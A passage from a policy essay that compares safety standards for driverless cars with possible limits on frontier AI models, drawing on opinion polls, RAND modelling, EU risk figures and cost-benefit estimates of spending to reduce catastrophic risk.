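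More recent polls show that Americans remain wary of driverless cars. YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that in May 2026, 65% thought a car driven by an average person was safer to ride in than a driverless one, 7% thought the reverse, and 71% wanted more regulation. Pew Research Center's *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (2026) reports that 71% would be uncomfortable riding in one. In an October 2025 Gallup poll, 58% thought roads would be safest if all or most cars had human drivers, up from 47% in 2018, according to James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest*.

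Demand for a stricter standard has also been stable. Two-thirds of Americans wanted one in a 2019 Reuters/Ipsos poll covered in Automotive Fleet's *Consumers Continue to Mistrust Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), and Consumer Reports found almost the same share, 68%, in 2026.

These polls are weaker evidence of a double standard than the experiments. Someone who believes that driverless cars are more dangerous than human drivers would want more regulation even if they held both to the same standard. That belief may be wrong, as Waymo's crash record suggests. The experiments avoid this problem because researchers tell participants how safe each car is. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) also points out that the research mostly measures how risky people find automated cars, and seldom how risky they find the human drivers around them.

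### What waiting for better cars could cost

If a strict standard keeps a safer car off the road, people die in crashes that the car would have avoided. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) presents a model of this effect by the researchers Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. It projects American road deaths from assumptions about how quickly people buy automated cars, how quickly the cars improve, how much people drive, and how safe ordinary cars become. Two of its scenarios are:

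| | Early release | Late release |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Year the cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety when they go on sale | 10% safer than the average human driver | Nearly perfect |
| Years until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In this comparison, waiting leads to about 520,000 more deaths, even though people adopt the better cars faster. This is partly because the cars released in 2020 have a 20-year head start, and partly because they learn from experience on the road. By 2035, five years before the later cars go on sale, the earlier ones are already about 90% safer than human drivers.

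Kalra and Groves modeled 500 such futures, comparing a policy of releasing cars once they are 10% safer than the average driver with waiting until they are 75% or 90% safer. According to RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, the full study, waiting never led to fewer deaths in the long term. The totals were similar at best, and in the worst case waiting led to more than half a million additional deaths.

This result depends on how the cars improve. If a company could make its cars nearly perfect by 2025 using test tracks and a small fleet, a strict standard would delay them by only five years, and far fewer people would die because of the delay. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of a company developing automated vehicles and said this had no influence on the work.

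Kalra thought the right threshold for releasing automated cars was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect, because a crash could cause a backlash that stops the whole industry. Suppose a backlash would prevent automated cars from saving any lives before 2070, and that only an early release could cause one. Based on the two scenarios, early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash was above about 47%.

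Neither scenario has come true. Nobody could buy a driverless car in 2020, but by mid-2026 Waymo's robotaxis had driven 270 million miles. Their 82% reduction in injury crashes falls between RAND's two stricter thresholds. A fleet of a few thousand cars was apparently enough to reach that level, which weakens the assumption that the public must buy imperfect cars in large numbers before the technology can become much safer. But the record also weakens the case for making Waymo wait longer, because on this measure its cars already meet the 75% threshold. It doesn't settle whether other companies should wait, or whether Waymo should wait to use freeways, where its cars have had trouble.

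### Is the written standard really so strict?

The evidence so far shows that people want automated cars to be several times safer than human drivers, and that enforcing this demand could lead to more deaths. It doesn't show that any government enforces it. A car exactly as safe as a comparable human-driven vehicle would pass the EU's test for unreasonable risk, and the EU's $10^{-7}$ figure only reflects current accident data. Ciuffo and colleagues suggest that raising the criteria over time may be good practice, but that suggestion, like their remark about the public's low acceptance of automated crashes, is voluntary guidance.

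The EU figure looks somewhat stricter when compared with American driving. Human drivers in the United States would have killed about three people over Waymo's 270 million miles. At an average of 30 miles an hour, that distance takes 9 million hours, so the human rate is about $3.3 \times 10^{-7}$ deaths per hour, roughly three times the EU figure. Some of this difference must come from Europe's safer roads, so the comparison doesn't show that the EU requires automated vehicles to be three times as safe as a European driver.

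At the American rate, human drivers would cause about 1,000 deaths a year over the hours driven by the imagined fleet of a million vehicles. The fleet would cause 300 at the EU rate, or 200 if a regulator required it to be five times as safe as American drivers. If meeting that requirement took an extra year, during which people drove themselves, the delay would cause 700 additional deaths and then prevent 100 a year, so it would take seven years to make up the loss. If the fleet would have improved that much within seven years anyway, the delay would cause more deaths than it prevented.

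The EU rules are stricter in other ways, such as placing the burden of proof on manufacturers and using a competent and careful driver as the benchmark, but they do not require cars to be four or five times as safe as people. The rival argument is therefore right about public opinion but only partly right about the law. The United States had no federal rules specific to automated driving in early 2026, so it is hard to find a strict national standard there to call an anomaly.

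### Does "strict for cars" imply "stricter for frontier models"?

Lawyers call this kind of inference *a fortiori*, meaning "with even stronger reason". If a nightclub turns away 17-year-olds because they are too young to drink, it should certainly turn away 12-year-olds. But if it turns away 17-year-olds because a group of them started a fight there last year, that rule gives no reason to turn away 12-year-olds, though they should still be kept out for a different reason.

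Whether strict limits on automated vehicles support strict limits on frontier AI depends on why the vehicle limits are strict. If the reason is that people overrate their own driving, it doesn't apply to frontier models, because people don't compare those models with themselves as drivers. If the reason is distrust of machines, it does apply, but a regulator who thinks this distrust is unjustified for cars shouldn't rely on it for AI.

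Fear of a backlash partly applies to frontier AI too. An early AI accident could lead to a ban that deprives people of useful models, just as an early crash could stop the automated vehicle industry. But this is a reason to prevent the accidents that would get the most attention, which may not be the ones that would kill the most people. It is also no reason to prevent extinction, because nobody would be left to react.

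Weak evidence is a much better reason for strictness. In Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what's safe enough?*, the engineer Philip Koopman argues that self-driving cars should be perhaps ten times safer than the average human before approval, because simulations can miss strange situations on real roads. If the tests could understate the danger by up to a factor of ten, a car that appears ten times safer than a human driver is at worst equally dangerous. This applies even more strongly to frontier models, whose safety cases could easily be wrong by a factor of a thousand.

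Concerns about consent also apply to both technologies, since each endangers people who never agreed to the risk. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman treats reducing total harm as only the starting point for deciding whether a car is safe enough. That position is reasonable for someone who cares about who bears a risk as well as how large it is. It supports protecting bystanders from both technologies, but it doesn't determine how many expected deaths to allow from either.

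So the vehicle regime's burden of proof and margin for error are worth copying even if the public's demands are excessive, because the reasons for them apply at least as strongly to frontier models. The demand that machines be five times as safe as humans rests mostly on reasons that apply less strongly to these models.

### A case that needs no cars

If nobody had invented the car, a frontier model that might kill everyone would be just as dangerous, and a government could, without any vehicle standard, still work out how much to spend on reducing the danger.

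The U.S. Department of Transportation currently values a statistical life at $14.2 million. The figure represents what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk, so it is equivalent to each person paying $14.20 to lower their chance of death by one in a million. About 340 million people live in the United States. If a safeguard lowers the chance that all of them die by one in a million, it prevents 340 expected deaths and is worth

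$$340{,}000{,}000 \times \$14.20 \approx \$4.8 \text{ billion}.$$

This gives no extra weight to deaths that happen together and no value to future generations. For comparison, preventing all 300 yearly deaths in the imagined fleet would be worth about $4.3 billion, or $4,300 per vehicle. A government that would pay $4.3 billion to prevent those deaths, but refused to pay $4.8 billion for the AI safeguard, would need to explain why.

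The American calculation leaves out about 96% of the people who would die. If everyone in the world counts equally, the same one-in-a-million cut in risk prevents 8,200 expected deaths and is worth $116 billion. Governments that consider only their own citizens will therefore tend to set frontier limits too loose.

The table shows the most a government should pay each year for a safeguard that halves the chance of everyone dying that year, if preventing one expected death is worth $14.2 million.

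| Yearly chance without the safeguard | Counting only Americans | Counting everyone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 20,000 | $121 billion | $2.9 trillion |
| 1 in 1 million | $2.4 billion | $58 billion |
| 1 in 27 million | $89 million | $2.2 billion |
| 1 in 1 billion | $2.4 million | $58 million |

The first row is roughly the superforecasters' estimate for AI, spread evenly over the century, and the third describes the imagined frontier model. There is a strong case for expensive safeguards if the first row is right, but only for cheap ones if the last row is.

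This method doesn't work for large reductions in risk. Lowering every American's chance of death by one percentage point would be worth $142,000 per person, or $48 trillion in total, which is more than the country produces in a year. People who would pay $14.20 for a one-in-a-million reduction can't pay 10,000 times as much for a one-in-a-hundred reduction. The figure also comes from a rich country, and poorer countries' governments would usually use a lower one.

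### How much should a government pay?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, apply this kind of analysis to nuclear war, pandemics and AI together. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least 5 billion people. They combine Toby Ord's published estimates of 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for nuclear war to get a 17% chance of a catastrophe in the next century, or about 1.85% in the next decade. On these estimates, an American's chance of dying in a catastrophe over that decade is about 1%, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

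They then consider a set of measures that would cost the United States less than $400 billion over ten years, such as better protective equipment, early detection of new pathogens, arms control and research into AI safety. They think these would lower the chance of a global catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save at least 181,500 American lives on average.

Shulman and Thornley deliberately choose economic assumptions that are unfavourable to their conclusion. They value a life at $7 million, the bottom of the Department of Transportation's range for 2021, and discount the benefits by 7% a year, as if they all arrived at the end of the decade. The benefits are still worth $646 billion, of which about $517 billion goes to Americans who are already alive. With the department's main figure for 2021, a 3% discount rate and a reduction of 0.5 points, which they consider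 more realistic, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

At today's value of $14.2 million, even with the 7% discount, the benefits of the smaller reduction rise to about $1.3 trillion. The programme would then need to lower the chance of catastrophe by only about 1 in 3,300 to be worth its cost. So people can reject several of the paper's assumptions and still accept its conclusion.

The weakest step is the 0.1-point reduction. Shulman and Thornley support it by asking readers to imagine many worlds like ours and judge whether the measures would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them. This clarifies the claim, but it is still a guess. For pandemics, they also argue from experience. COVID-19 may have cost the United States $16 trillion, so the measures would be worthwhile if they slightly reduced the chance of a similar pandemic. Nobody can make a similar argument about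 AI, because no comparable AI disaster has happened.

AI also accounts for little of the programme. The paper allows up to $10 billion over the decade for AI safety and governance, which would have to lower the chance of a global catastrophe by about 1 in 130,000 to be worth the money at today's value. That seems a low bar. But the paper's argument is about government spending, whereas a limit on frontier models could also delay the medical advances and other benefits that people hope for. Anyone using the paper to justify a particular limit would first have to include these losses in the calculation.

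The paper is most useful for showing that a strict policy can be justified with few assumptions. It explicitly avoids relying on the interests of future generations, because voters would not accept the sacrifices that a policy based on those interests could require. Shulman and Thornley suggest that preventing a death from nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic might deserve a higher value than preventing a traffic death, as some agencies have recommended for cancer. But their reason is that such deaths are unpleasant, and their calculation doesn't depend on the higher value.

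### Four rules for both technologies

To be consistent, a regulator could apply one rule to both vehicles and frontier models. The table applies four such rules to the imagined fleet with 300 deaths a year and to a frontier model that kills either everyone or no one.

| Rule | When it calls for tighter control of the frontier model | What it implies for vehicles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal expected deaths | The yearly chance of killing everyone is above 1 in 27 million | No change, or looser limits if deaths avoided by replacing human drivers count |
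| Equal cost per expected death prevented | A safeguard costs less than $14.2 million per expected death | Looser where a requirement costs more than that, or delays a car that is already safer |
| Extra weight for catastrophe (exponent of 1.2) | The yearly chance is above 1 in 2.6 billion | No change for separate crashes, tighter for fleet-wide failures |
| Preserving the ability to correct | Waiting could reveal a danger that nobody could undo after release | Looser for small trials, tighter for updates to a whole fleet |

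Under the first rule, one of the two ways of restoring consistency is more plausible than the other. If the yearly chance of extinction is 1 in 20,000, the frontier model causes 410,000 expected deaths a year. A regulator could restore consistency by letting the fleet kill that many people, but nobody would want that. If the chance is one in a billion, the model causes about eight expected deaths, and the rule would allow a looser limit on the model than on the fleet. The rule also ignores the benefits of both technologies. If it counted lives saved, the fleet would look better because it replaces more dangerous drivers, and the model might look better too.

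The rule of equal cost takes better account of what a limit sacrifices. A safeguard that costs $1 billion a year and halves the yearly risk of extinction is worthwhile if that risk would otherwise be above about 1 in 58 million, counting everyone in the world, or above 1 in 2.4 million, counting only Americans. The rule gives the clearest support for relaxing vehicle standards, because a requirement that keeps a safer car off the road costs money and leads to more deaths. It can therefore favour both looser rules for cars and tighter ones for frontier models.

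Giving catastrophes extra weight justifies a separate limit on shared faults, but not a looser limit on ordinary crashes. In the earlier example, a bad update to the imagined fleet killed 3,300 people. If such updates were allowed to cause as much harm as the fleet's 300 ordinary deaths a year, a neutral regulator would permit one about every 11 years, and a regulator using an exponent of 1.2 would permit one about every 56 years. The EU's average death rate doesn't limit shared faults separately, so the vehicle rules may be too lax on this point.

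The last rule depends less on the total risk than on what cannot be undone after each kind of release. Suppose 1,500 robotaxis were ten times as deadly as the EU figure. Driving ten hours a day, they would kill about one person every two months, and the company could withdraw them as soon as the problem became clear. A regulator could reasonably allow such a trial with less evidence than it would require for a million cars.

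For frontier models, the rule mainly affects the publication of weights. In the earlier example, a year's delay led to a million deaths, so it was worthwhile only if it lowered the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 8,000. If people could use the model on the company's servers in the meantime, delaying publication of the weights might lose only 1% of the benefits, or 10,000 lives. The delay would then be worthwhile if it lowered the risk by 1 in 800,000.

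The table also shows that catastrophe aversion often doesn't change which technology a regulator considers worse. If the yearly chance of extinction is above 1 in 27 million, the frontier model causes more expected deaths than the fleet, so even a neutral regulator would restrict the model more. If the chance is below 1 in 2.6 billion, even a regulator with an exponent of 1.2 would consider the fleet worse. The two regulators disagree only if the chance lies between those figures, and nobody can estimate the risk from AI precisely enough to tell whether it does.
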